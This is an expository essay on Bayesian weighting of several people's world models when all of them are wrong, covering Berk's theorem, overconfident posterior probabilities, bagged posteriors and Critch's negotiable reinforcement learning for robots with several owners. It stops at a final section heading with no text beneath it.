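# Weighting people's models of the world by how well they predict, when every model is wrong

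## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

An AI system that works for several people often receives several descriptions of the world, which can contradict each other. The system can give each description a weight and raise the weights of those that predict its observations well. The usual argument for this rule assumes that one of the descriptions is correct. When all of them are wrong, the system still computes weights and acts on them, but the argument no longer shows that this is sensible.

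Suppose Ana and Ben run a clothing shop together and use an assistant program to order stock. Ana believes sales repeat last year's pattern, and Ben believes they follow the weather. For a given week, Ana's model gives a 30% chance of selling more than a hundred coats, and Ben's gives 60%. The shop sells 120. The assistant doubles the weight of Ben's model relative to Ana's, because Ben's gave twice the probability to what happened, and it repeats the comparison every week. By spring it may be ordering almost entirely on Ben's forecasts, even though neither model accounts for the discount store that opened across the street in January.

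Systems of this kind can be small or large. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) mentions office software that a team controls jointly, household robots that a family runs together, and security systems that companies or nations share.

The U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service has used the weighting rule since 1995 to manage duck hunting. Its *Adaptive Harvest Management* explains that biologists have long disagreed about whether hunting deaths add to natural deaths or whether fewer ducks die naturally when hunters take more. The agency has therefore kept several population models, each with a weight. Every year it picks the hunting rules that do best under the current weights and records what each model predicts for the next breeding population. After the population survey, it raises the weights of the models that agreed with the count and lowers the others. The agency expects this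 cycle eventually to identify the model that most appropriately describes the population. In its report for the 2025 season, *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), it expects to find the best overall predictor of changes in abundance, which need not be a correct model. It now uses a single integrated model for mid-continent mallards but still updates model weights for black ducks and eastern mallards.

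### Whose beliefs, and whose interests

The duck models are all used to pursue one objective for each population, usually the largest sustainable harvest, so their weights concern only beliefs. Ana and Ben, however, may want different things. Each is a principal, a person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating AI agents that answer to different owners, adds that an agent is accountable to its principal. It calls a session multi-principal when two or more independent principals have agents in it and none has authority over the others' agents.

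With several principals, a system also needs some way to trade one person's gain against another's loss. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe an assistant that picks, among the actions its rules permit, the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a),$$

where $U_i(a)$ measures how good the action is for user $i$ and $w_i$ is that user's priority. Somebody outside the system sets the $w_i$. In one of their tests a chief executive's instruction to halt a project outranks an engineer's request to continue it, and forecasting skill has no part in the ranking.

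The word "weight" can mean two things. A weight on beliefs determines how much a person's model shapes the system's predictions, while a weight on interests determines how much that person's gains and losses count when the system compares actions.

Suppose Ana owes money to a bank and wants little cash tied up in stock, while Ben wants full shelves and is better at forecasting sales. If Ben's growing weight applies only to beliefs, the assistant uses his forecasts to work out how each order would affect both Ana's cash and Ben's shelves, and Ana may well be better off. If the weight also applies to interests, Ana's poor forecasts of coat sales reduce her say over the debt.

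Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied a machine that evaluates what is good for each person using that person's own beliefs, and gives more priority to the utility of whoever predicts its inputs better. Critch grants that people often consider such a mixture of "is" and "ought" a type error. He also lists as an open problem that participants may have an incentive to distort the beliefs they report. A proposal to give the better predictor more weight needs to specify whether that weight applies to the person's beliefs or to their interests.

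### World models and why they are nearly always wrong

Ana's belief about last year's pattern is a world model in the broad sense, meaning a description of how the world works that gives probabilities to what the system will observe. Those probabilities may depend on what the system does. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for models that a machine has learned and that predict the consequences of actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) requires a world model to answer questions about what would happen after a given output from the AI, and it includes models that engineers write by hand and models that human experts audit.

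*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) gives the standard definition of a wrong model. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters exactly reproduces the process that generates the data, and correctly specified otherwise. A set of models is misspecified if it does not contain that process.

Models that people supply almost never pass this test. They simplify, because a complete probability model contains infinitely many statements and an expert has time to think about only a few of them. Jewson makes this point about a statistician's prior beliefs, and adds that large observational datasets make the data-generating process itself hard to model correctly. Models also leave out variables, as Ana's and Ben's both leave out the discount store. Such an omission can look like bad data, because an observation that seems to be an outlier may come from a component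 that the model lacks.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind a world model may hold only part of the time, and that a system's own presence can make a prediction wrong. For example, a self-driving car may build up a good safety record among human drivers who then, once they are used to such cars, begin to drive more aggressively around them. The safety record then no longer reflects the conditions the car faces. Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers can write adequate models by hand where they know or control the environment, as with aircraft controllers. They doubt this is possible for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, which are the settings where principals are most likely to disagree.

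More data will not generally solve the problem. In models with a fixed number of parameters, a poor choice of starting beliefs loses its influence as observations accumulate, but Jewson points out that a wrong account of how the data arise does not.

A misspecified model can still predict well. Its predictive fit is the probability it gave to the observations that then occurred, and the weighting rule gives more weight to models with better fit. Good fit does not guarantee good decisions. Wang and colleagues describe a robot near a hidden obstacle. If its internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path and the planner takes it. They add that a planner searching for the best action tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. An error that barely affects average fit can therefore determine what the system does.

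### Bayes' rule for weights

The weighting rule has an exact form. Let each model $k$ have a starting weight $w_k$, with all the weights adding up to one, and let $p_k(y)$ be the probability that model $k$ gave to the observation $y$. After the observation, Bayes' rule makes the new weight

$$w_k' = \frac{w_k\,p_k(y)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(y)}.$$

The numerator is larger when the model gave a higher probability to what happened. The denominator rescales the weights so they add up to one again.

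Two forecasters of a coin start at equal weight. The first gives heads a probability of 40%, the second 65%, and the coin lands heads. Multiplying each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to heads gives 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.200 and 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.525, gives new weights of about 0.38 and 0.62. If the coin had landed tails, the products would have been 0.300 and 0.175, and the new weights about 0.63 and 0.37.

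Statisticians call the result the posterior weight. For each further observation, the rule multiplies in another probability, so the weights depend on the whole record. The order of the observations doesn't matter when the forecasts are fixed in advance, as they are here. Bayesian model averaging uses posterior weights to combine the models' predictions. After the head, the combined probability of heads on the next toss is 0.38 × 0.40 + 0.62 × 0.65, or about 0.55. The same formula applies to a model with unknown parameters, whose $p_k(y)$ is an average over the possible parameter values, weighted by how plausible each value was beforehand.

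Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) write in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that model averaging is optimal if the prior, including the starting weights, is correct and the candidate models together cover the true process.

### The log score and KL divergence

Long products of probabilities are awkward to handle, so statisticians usually work with their logarithms. The log score of a forecast is

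$$S(p,y) = \log p(y),$$

the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the observed outcome. When the coin lands heads, the two forecasters score log 0.40 = −0.92 and log 0.65 = −0.43. Zero is the best possible score. Added up over many outcomes, the log score becomes the log-likelihood. The gap between the two scores here, 0.49, is also the logarithm of the ratio between the new weights. Between models that start at equal weight, the one with the higher total log score always has the higher posterior weight.

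Other ways of scoring forecasts can rank people differently. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, imagines a football match between Brazil and Ghana, which Brazil wins. One forecaster had given 50% to a Brazilian win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss. Another had given 55%, 45% and 0%. The Brier score, which adds up squared errors over all three outcomes, puts the first forecaster ahead, although the second gave more probability to what happened. The log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so it puts the second ahead. Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

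Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity. MacKay compares this to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. Bayes' rule likewise cuts the weight of a model that makes this mistake to zero, and no later success can raise it again.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much log score a model loses on average, per observation, compared with the true process. If the true process gives outcome $y$ the probability $g(y)$, then

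$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p) = \sum_y g(y)\,\log\frac{g(y)}{p(y)}.$$

For a fair coin and the forecaster who says 40%, the KL divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.6), or about 0.020. It is zero only if the model matches the true process. Each proper score has its own divergence, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) identifies KL divergence as the one for the log score.

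MacKay interprets the KL divergence in terms of betting. If a gambler knows the true probabilities and bets the share of her money that makes it grow fastest in the long run, her money grows at an average logarithmic rate equal to the KL divergence of the bookmaker's probabilities from the true ones. Her money would grow by about 2% a toss on average if the bookmaker priced this fair coin at 40% heads.

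Nobody can calculate a model's KL divergence directly when the true process is unknown. The difference between two models' divergences is easier to estimate, because the unknown part is the same for both and cancels out, leaving the difference in their average log scores.

### M-closed and M-open

José Bernardo and Adrian Smith introduced the standard names for these situations in their 1994 book *Bayesian Theory*. The letter M stands for the set of candidate models. In an M-closed problem, the true process is one of the candidates, although nobody knows which. In an M-open problem, it is not among them and nobody can write it down, perhaps because it is too complicated or the necessary expertise is missing. Bernardo and Smith also had an intermediate category, M-complete, in which the analyst can conceive of the true process but leaves it out of the set, for instance because it is too hard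 to compute with. The border between M-open and M-complete is not firm, and *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that the literature does not entirely agree on the definitions.

Most theory concerns the M-closed case, but most applications are M-open. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) calls M-open the more realistic setting for economic models. *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* (2018) says, "In real life, we are just about always in the M-open scenario."

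This makes it unclear what the weights mean. In an M-closed problem, a weight of 0.62 is the probability that the second forecaster's model is the true one. If everyone knows that both models are false, each model's probability of being true is zero, even before the first toss. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* reports this as the main objection to Bayesian averaging in M-open problems, then assumes that users are comfortable assigning the starting weights anyway.

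Jewson reviews a more substantial answer, which does without a true model. Bayes' rule turns out to solve an optimisation problem. Among all possible sets of weights $q$, the posterior weights are those that minimise

$$\sum_k q_k\,\bigl(-\log p_k(y)\bigr) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,w).$$

The first term is small when models with good log scores get most of the weight, and the second is small when the new weights stay close to the old ones. For the coin that landed heads, keeping the weights equal gives a total of 0.674, and moving all the weight to the second forecaster gives 1.124. The Bayesian weights, 0.38 and 0.62, give 0.644, the lowest possible total. A person can accept this compromise between fit and caution while believing that every model is false, provided that the log score measures the kind of error they care about and the two terms are in the right proportion.

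Tempering and stacking are two of the best-known remedies for misspecification. Tempering raises the likelihood to a power called the learning rate, which is usually below one, so that each observation changes the weights less. Stacking chooses the weights that give the combined prediction the best score on data not used to fit the models, instead of updating the weights by Bayes' rule.

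## Two wrong forecasters of a coin: where Bayesian weight goes

Two forecasters, A and B, predict the tosses of a fair coin. A always gives heads a probability of 40% and B always gives it 65%, so both are wrong. They start with equal weights, and the system updates them by Bayes' rule after every toss.

The log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's weight to B's, are the easiest quantity to follow. The two weights are equal when the log odds are zero, and A holds 99% of the weight when they are 4.6. A head adds log(0.40/0.65) = −0.486 to the log odds, and a tail adds log(0.60/0.35) = +0.539. Heads and tails are equally common, so the log odds drift towards A by about 0.027 per toss on average. This drift equals the difference between the two KL divergences, 0.0472 for B and 0.0204 for A (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms).

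The drift is small compared with the noise. A single toss moves the log odds by about half a unit in one direction or the other, nearly twenty times the average drift. Over $n$ tosses the drift adds up to $0.027n$, while the standard deviation grows only as $0.51\sqrt{n}$. After 200 tosses the expected log odds are 5.3 with a standard deviation of 7.2, so B is often still ahead. After 2,000 tosses they are 53 with a standard deviation of 23. The binomial distribution gives these chances:

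| Tosses | B is ahead | B holds over 99% | A holds over 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34% | 6% | 16% |
| 200 | 22% | 9% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 0.9% | 0.6% | 98% |

As the tosses accumulate, the chance that B, the worse forecaster, holds nearly all the weight rises and then falls. After 200 tosses, one forecaster holds over 99% of the weight in about 62% of runs, and in roughly one in seven of those runs it is B. The drift takes about 370 tosses to equal one standard deviation. If the gap between the two divergences were half as large and the noise the same, it would take four times as many.

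In the long run A's weight approaches 100%, so the combined forecast approaches A's 40%, ten points from the truth. After thousands of tosses, the combined forecast is worse than it was before the first toss, when equal weights gave 52.5%. A fixed mixture with 60% of the weight on A would have given exactly 50%.

### Berk's theorem

The coin illustrates a general result from Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. For a finite list of models, suppose the observations are independent draws from a true process $g$, which the system's actions do not affect, and every model has a positive starting weight and a finite KL divergence. If model 1 has a smaller divergence than any other model, its posterior weight tends to one with probability one.

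The proof compares model 1 with a rival $k$. After $n$ observations,

$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{w_1^{(n)}}{w_k^{(n)}}=\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{w_1}{w_k}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_1(y_i)}{p_k(y_i)}.$$

The first term on the right contains only the starting weights, and it vanishes as $n$ grows. The second is an average of independent quantities. By the law of large numbers it tends to its expected value, which is

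$$\Delta_k=\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_k)-\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_1)>0.$$

The odds of model 1 against model $k$ therefore grow roughly like $e^{n\Delta_k}$. Since there are finitely many rivals, their combined weight goes to zero. This holds even if model 1 is not correct, or even good.

The starting weights affect only how long this takes. If A had started with 1% of the weight, the drift would have taken about 170 tosses to make the two forecasters' weights equal.

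Berk's theorem also covers models with a continuous parameter. The posterior concentrates on a set of parameter values that may contain more than one point, and Berk gives an example in which it never settles within that set. Berk's *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) gives conditions under which it converges to a single point. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that the posterior still gathers near the candidates with the smallest KL divergence when the model is too flexible to describe with a fixed number of parameters. How fast it does so depends on how rich the set of candidates is and how much starting weight lies close to the best ones. All these results require conditions, and when the conditions fail, the posterior may not settle on the best model.

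### Intervals of the wrong width

Many world models contain an adjustable number, such as the coin's probability of heads, and Bayes' rule spreads weight over its possible values. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of this weight. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that if the model is correct and reasonably smooth, and there is plenty of data, such intervals contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments.

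Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed what remains of this guarantee when the model is wrong. The posterior still approaches a bell curve whose width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Its centre is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value that gives the data the highest probability, and that estimate approaches the least wrong value. But the curve's width depends on how informative each observation is under the model, while the estimate's actual scatter depends on the true process, so the interval can be in the right place but have the wrong width.

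Suppose a clerk records every toss of a fair coin twice, and an analyst estimates the probability of heads as if all the entries were independent. The estimate still approaches 50%, but the analyst believes there were twice as many tosses as there were. The analyst's 95% interval is therefore too narrow, and contains 50% only about 83% of the time. More tosses do not help, because the width of the interval and the scatter of the estimates shrink at the same rate.

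Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a normal model that assumes a variance of one. If the true standard deviation is 2, a nominal 95% interval for the mean covers it about 67% of the time, and if it is one half, the interval covers the mean almost always. In both examples the wrong model still gives the right value of the quantity of interest. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) points out that even then the coverage can be arbitrarily far from the nominal level. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves versions of the theorem that replace the usual smoothness conditions with a requirement that the log-likelihood be concave in the parameter and the prior be log-concave.

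In a system that weighs people's models, a narrow posterior therefore shows how sharply the data separate the parameter values under the model's own assumptions, not how close any of those values is to the truth.

### Two forecasters who are equally wrong

Now suppose one forecaster gives heads a 40% chance and the other gives it 60%. They are equally wrong about a fair coin, so neither predicts better on average, but their Bayesian weights still don't stay near one half.

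Each head now moves the log odds by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 towards the forecaster who said 60%, and each tail moves them back by the same amount. The log odds follow a random walk with no drift, and their spread grows with the number of tosses. After 1,000 tosses their standard deviation is about 12.8, while log odds beyond 4.6 in either direction give one forecaster a weight above 99%. Both weights stay between 1% and 99% only if there are 495 to 505 heads, which has a probability of 27.2%. In the other 73% of runs, one forecaster has over 99% of the weight even though the two are equally bad.

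Yang and Zhu (2018) analysed this example in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*. They calculate that after a million tosses, the chance of moderate weights is below 1%. In the limit, each forecaster gets all the weight in half of the datasets. Within a single long run, the lead keeps switching at longer and longer intervals, so which forecaster is ahead depends on when someone looks.

Exact ties are rare in practice, but near ties cause the same problem for a long time. Yang and Zhu write that "the method becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable." They also compare forecasts of 42% and 60%. The 42% forecast is less wrong and eventually gets nearly all the weight. After 1,000 tosses, though, the 60% forecast has over 99% of the weight in 14.8% of datasets, and the chance of this is above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611.

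The trouble nearly disappears when both forecasters err in the same direction, as with 40% and 42%. The reason lies in the noise. For a fair coin and forecasts $a$ and $b$, the standard deviation of the log odds per toss is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left|\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{b}{1-b}\right|,$$

which depends only on how far apart the forecasts are. Forecasts of 40% and 42% respond to each toss in almost the same way, so little noise enters the comparison, and by the time either can build up a large lead it is almost always the better one. Forecasts on opposite sides of the truth can be nearly tied in accuracy while each toss pushes them strongly apart. People who disagree sharply about how the world works are likely to supply models of this opposed kind.

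Yang and Zhu find a milder problem when two models make the same predictions once their parameters have adjusted to the data. Suppose a balance is accurate, but under one model it reads too low by some unknown amount, and under the other it reads too high. With more data, the estimated bias in both models approaches zero, but the weights do not settle at one half. If the models assume the right amount of measurement noise, the weight of either is equally likely to end up anywhere between zero and one. This matters less for decisions, since the two models by then make the same predictions.

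### Evolutionary trees, economies and brain scans

Biologists ran into this problem before they could explain it. They use DNA to work out the order in which species branched off from one another. Each candidate tree, together with a model of how DNA changes, assigns a probability to the observed sequences, and Bayes' rule uses these probabilities to calculate the trees' posterior weights. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, used 739 DNA sites and gave a sensible tree a probability of 0.9999. Yang and Zhu report that by 2018 most branches had an estimated probability of 100%, and researchers commonly reported only the lower ones.

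Some of these probabilities had to be wrong, since different models of DNA change could give near certainty to incompatible trees from the same data. Goldman and Yang had described the pattern a decade earlier, in which the method's confidence grew faster than its accuracy as more data were added (*Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution*, 2008).

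Yang and Zhu tested their explanation on artificial DNA sequences whose true history they knew. In one simulation, four species split from a common ancestor at the same moment. Some DNA sites changed faster than others, but the model used to analyze them gave all sites the same rate. The analysis compared the three trees that group the species into pairs, all equally wrong, on 1,000 datasets of each size. A single tree received over 99% of the probability in 8% of the smallest datasets and 97% of the largest.

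A second simulation was closer to a real study, because one of the three trees was correct. In that tree, a very short branch separated the two pairs of species, and the model of DNA change was wrong as before. With 1,000 sites, an incorrect tree received over 99% of the probability in 3.8% of datasets. This share was 16.6% with 10,000 sites, 9.7% with 100,000 and zero with a million, so it rose and then fell, as B's did in the coin table. Going from 1,000 sites to 10,000 would have more than quadrupled a biologist's risk of being almost certain of a wrong tree.

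A competing explanation is that neighbouring DNA sites depend on one another, so an analysis that treats them as independent counts some evidence twice. Yang and Zhu reply that this should produce more extreme probabilities in DNA that codes for proteins, whereas the more extreme ones come from non-coding DNA. Their simulations show that wrong models are enough to produce false certainty, but cannot show how much of the certainty in published trees comes from wrong models.

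Adding a forecaster who says 50%, the true probability, would fix the coin example, so one could also blame the analyst for leaving that forecaster out. Biologists have tried the equivalent by giving some starting weight to a tree in which all the species split at once. Yang and Zhu object that such a tree may be biologically implausible and that the results become extremely sensitive to the starting weights. They grant that one may accept the result of Bayes' rule. But biologists have had three decades to improve their models of DNA change, and Yang and Zhu do not think a good method should react so strongly to the errors that remain.

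Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found similar behaviour in two well-known studies from other fields. One compared nine versions of the Smets–Wouters model, a standard starting point for the models that central banks use to analyse policy. One version received a posterior probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues then drew 1,000 new datasets by resampling blocks of the original time series (the bootstrap) and recalculated the probabilities for each. In 35% of these datasets, one version received a probability above 0.99, but which version it was varied among five of the nine. The economists who built the model had continued with the base version even though its probability was 0.01.

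The other study used brain scans to test which of three regions first receives the sound of speech. The published probability for one region was 1.00. Most resamples of the 25 subjects confirmed this result, but a noticeable share gave conclusive evidence for a different region. Resampling only approximates collecting new data, so these shares are approximate too. Still, 1.00 is too high a probability for a conclusion that can reverse when a few subjects drop out of the sample.

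Oelrich and colleagues showed that, in linear regression, the log odds between two models are noisier when the models' best predictions lie far apart, when the models are flexible in ways they do not share, and when they underestimate how variable the data are. How wrong the models are has no direct effect, and it does not appear in the formula for the coin either. It matters indirectly, because very wrong models have more room to differ from each other. Oelrich and colleagues conclude that using a few widely separated models, a common way to represent uncertainty, is especially likely to produce false certainty.

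### Averaging over resampled data

Huggins and Miller (2020) use this kind of resampling as a remedy in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*. From $N$ observations, the analyst draws $M$ at random with replacement, so some observations appear several times and others not at all. The analyst computes the posterior weights for this resampled dataset, repeats the procedure about a hundred times, and averages the results. If small changes in the data would have moved most of the weight to a different model, the averaged weights are split between the models.

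Huggins and Miller proved that when two models are equally wrong, the ordinary posterior weight on each goes to zero or one with equal probability. When the weight is averaged over resampled datasets as large as the original ($M=N$), it is equally likely to land anywhere between zero and one. If $M$ grows more slowly than $N$ but faster than $\sqrt{N}$, the averaged weight tends to one half, whatever the starting weights.

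When one model is better, the outcome depends on the expected log odds divided by their standard deviation. If this ratio is 2, the ordinary posterior overwhelmingly favours the worse model in about one dataset in 44. By Huggins and Miller's formula, the averaged posterior with $M=N$ gives the worse model over 90% in about 5 datasets in 10,000. (Their text gives 7 in 100,000, which does not agree with the formula.)

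After 200 tosses, the ratio for A and B is about 0.74. The ordinary rule typically gives A more than 99% of the weight, but in about 14% of runs it gives B over 90%. Averaging over resampled tosses typically gives A about 76%, and it gives B over 90% in only about 2% of runs. With enough tosses, though, averaging also gives A all the weight, and the forecast is still ten percentage points off.

The method also helped with real data when Huggins and Miller reconstructed the family tree of 13 whale species and the hippopotamus under five models of molecular evolution. For each model, they collected the trees that made up 99% of the posterior probability. With ordinary weights, the simplest model shared almost no probability with any of the others, but with averaged weights every pair of models overlapped, typically by 30% to 50%. Under all the DNA models, the averaged weights still gave substantial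 probability to the two trees that the most complex DNA model favoured, so the overlap among these models did not come merely from spreading weight thinly over very many trees.

When one of the models is correct, the averaged weights approach certainty more slowly. Huggins and Miller suggest $M=N^{0.95}$ as a default, which means samples of about 700 for 1,000 observations. When the models are probably badly wrong and data are plentiful, they suggest $N^{0.75}$, or about 180. Averaging also takes roughly a hundred times as much computation, although computers can run the parts in parallel. The theory covers only independent observations, which excludes most of the data a system collects when it follows a household or a market over time.

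### What "least wrong" means

By Berk's theorem, Bayesian weight concentrates on the model with the best average log score under the conditions that produced the data. How people intend to use the forecasts doesn't affect which model that is.

Suppose a dealer offers the system a ticket for 45 cents that pays $1 if the fair coin lands heads. The ticket is worth 50 cents, so the system should buy it. B's forecast of 65% leads to that decision, but A's forecast of 40% does not. The system buys as long as its combined forecast is above 45%, which is true until A's weight reaches 80%. After that it turns down every such ticket. At a price of 55 cents, the system should decline, and only A's forecast leads to that decision. The log score ranks A first in both cases because it doesn't depend on the price.

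A change in conditions can also reverse the ranking. Suppose that after 2,000 tosses someone swaps the coin for one that lands heads 60% of the time. B's forecast is now much better than A's, with a KL divergence of 0.005 against 0.081. But at the swap the expected log odds in favor of A are 53, and they fall by only about 0.076 per toss. On average, it takes around 700 tosses of the new coin for the two models to reach equal weight, and for most of that time the system's forecast stays close to 40%. Bayes' rule treats old and new tosses as equally relevant because each model describes one unchanging process.

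The log score is also unusually sensitive to rare events, because its penalty has no upper limit. Jewson points out that removing one outlier, or slightly changing the probability a model gives to extreme values, can change which parameter value counts as least wrong. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, warn that the posterior may settle on a value that is neither meaningful nor desirable, particularly when some of the data are contaminated. Analysts can replace the log score with a measure that penalizes surprises less severely. Many such measures still lead to the true value if the model is correct, though they use the data less efficiently. When the model is wrong, they lead to different values, so choosing a measure partly means deciding which errors matter.

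### A probability of zero

The penalty is most severe when a model rules out something that then happens. Suppose A's model allows only heads and tails, while B's reserves one chance in ten thousand for the coin landing on its edge. If the coin ever lands on its edge, A's weight drops to zero permanently. In the terms of Berk's theorem, A's KL divergence is infinite if the coin has any chance of landing on its edge, so B gets all the weight in the long run despite forecasting heads and tails less well.

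The rule cannot distinguish a forecaster who forgot an unlikely case from one who understands nothing about coins. If B had forgotten that case too, the denominator in Bayes' rule would be zero and the new weights would be undefined.

If A had given the edge even a one-in-a-billion chance, the event would have reduced A's weight relative to B's by a factor of 100,000, and A's usual advantage would have made this up in about 430 tosses on average. Averaging over resampled datasets also reduces the loss, because with $M=N$ about 37% of them omit any given observation, and A keeps its weight in those. Whether that is desirable depends on the event. A harmless oddity should perhaps not eliminate a good forecaster, but a good record on ordinary days does not excuse a model that rules out a fire in the building.

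## A shared robot whose owners disagree about the world

In the coin example, the weights determined only whose forecast the system used. A robot with several owners must also decide whose wishes to serve. Critch proved in 2017 that, under certain conditions, the robot must give more weight to both the forecasts and the wishes of the owner who better predicts its observations. Critch and Russell gave a shorter account the same year, and Desai, Critch and Russell added an experiment in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). They call the framework negotiable reinforcement learning.

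Critch assumes that the owners choose the robot's policy, a full plan of what to do after every possible series of observations, before the robot starts work. He also assumes that they will not settle for one policy if another would suit one of them better and the other no worse, with each judging by their own beliefs. Such a policy is Pareto-optimal in advance. The shift in priority follows from that condition, without any assumption that good forecasters deserve more.

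### A bet over a cake

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

The robot could always split the cake, which gives each owner 20. Or it could give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob also expects 27. Both prefer this plan, even though it yields a total of only 30 and splitting yields 40.

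The plan is a bet on the cake's color. Compared with splitting the cake, Alice gives up her half if it is green, an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2 by her beliefs, and gets the other half if it is red, an expected gain of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Bob's calculation is the same with the colors swapped, so each expects a net gain of 7. Critch and Russell compare this to two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The year affects none of their other plans, but once they bet, it determines whom the arbiter must pay.

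A robot that gives each owner's utility a fixed weight cannot carry out this plan. If Alice's weight is below one third, it always gives Bob the whole cake. Between one third and two thirds, it always splits the cake, and above two thirds, it always gives Alice the whole cake. At exactly one third or two thirds, two actions tie, and the robot could use the colour to choose between them. Critch and Russell find that even then, one of the owners has an expected utility of at most 20.

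### The mixture argument

The proof turns a problem with two owners into a problem with one.

It models each owner's outlook as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which specifies what states the world can be in, how the robot's actions change them, what the robot will observe, and how much the owner values each course of events. The owners may disagree about nearly all of this. They have to agree only on which actions the robot can take, which observations it can make, and how many steps it will run for.

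Every policy then has two scores, the utility Alice expects from it by her beliefs and the utility Bob expects by his. Each policy is a point on a graph with these scores as coordinates. The robot can also pick at random between two policies at the start and stick with its choice, and this reaches any point on the straight line between them. The points therefore fill a polygon without dents. Pareto-optimal policies lie on its upper right edge, and each of them maximises

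$$w_A\,E_A[U_A] + w_B\,E_B[U_B]$$

for some weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ that are not negative and add up to one. Here $E_A[U_A]$ is Alice's utility as she expects it, and $E_B[U_B]$ is Bob's as he expects it.

The weighted sum above is also the robot's expected payoff in an imaginary problem that starts with a coin toss that the robot doesn't see. The coin lands heads with probability $w_A$. If it lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and the robot's task is to maximise her utility. If it lands tails, the world works as Bob believes and the task is to maximise his. A policy that is Pareto-optimal for the two owners is therefore an ordinary optimal policy for this single problem.

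In that problem the robot can learn about the coin. If the cake is red, which Alice thought likely and Bob did not, the coin probably landed heads. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads is proportional to $w_A$ times the probability that Alice gave to the observations so far. The same coin determines whose utility counts, so evidence for Alice's beliefs is also evidence that the robot should serve Alice. After observations $o_1,\dots,o_t$, the robot picks the action $a$ that maximises

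$$\sum_j w_j\,P_j(o_1,\dots,o_t)\,E_j[U_j \mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\,a].$$

$P_j$ is the probability that owner $j$ gave to the observations, given what the robot had done. By Critch's theorem, a robot with a Pareto-optimal policy weights each owner's expected utility, calculated from that owner's beliefs alone, by a starting weight times this probability. Conversely, any policy that follows this rule is Pareto-optimal, at least if both starting weights are above zero. (With a weight of zero, the robot might pass up a chance to help the owner it ignores without hurting the other.) The theorem extends to any number of owners.

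In the cake example, suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. If the cake is red, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, splitting it scores 0.50 × 20 = 10, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, so the robot gives it all to Alice.

The theorem does not determine the starting weights, so the owners have to bargain over them. Critch points out that a robot that serves one owner and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal. In the cake example, a short calculation shows that the bet is the best policy for any starting weight for Alice between 18% and 82%. Above 82%, she gets the whole cake if it is red and half if it is green, and above 95% she gets the whole cake either way. Raising her weight from 40% to 60% would therefore change nothing, but raising it from just below 82% to just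 above would reduce Bob's expected utility by a third.

When the owners share the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights never change. The result then reduces to an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, under which a group should maximise a fixed weighted sum of its members' utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that researchers usually cite Harsanyi's theorem when they argue that AI systems should serve people's combined preferences, and repeats Critch and Russell's point that the theorem requires common beliefs. The essay also criticises combining preferences in this way on practical, political and foundational grounds.

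### What other rules give up

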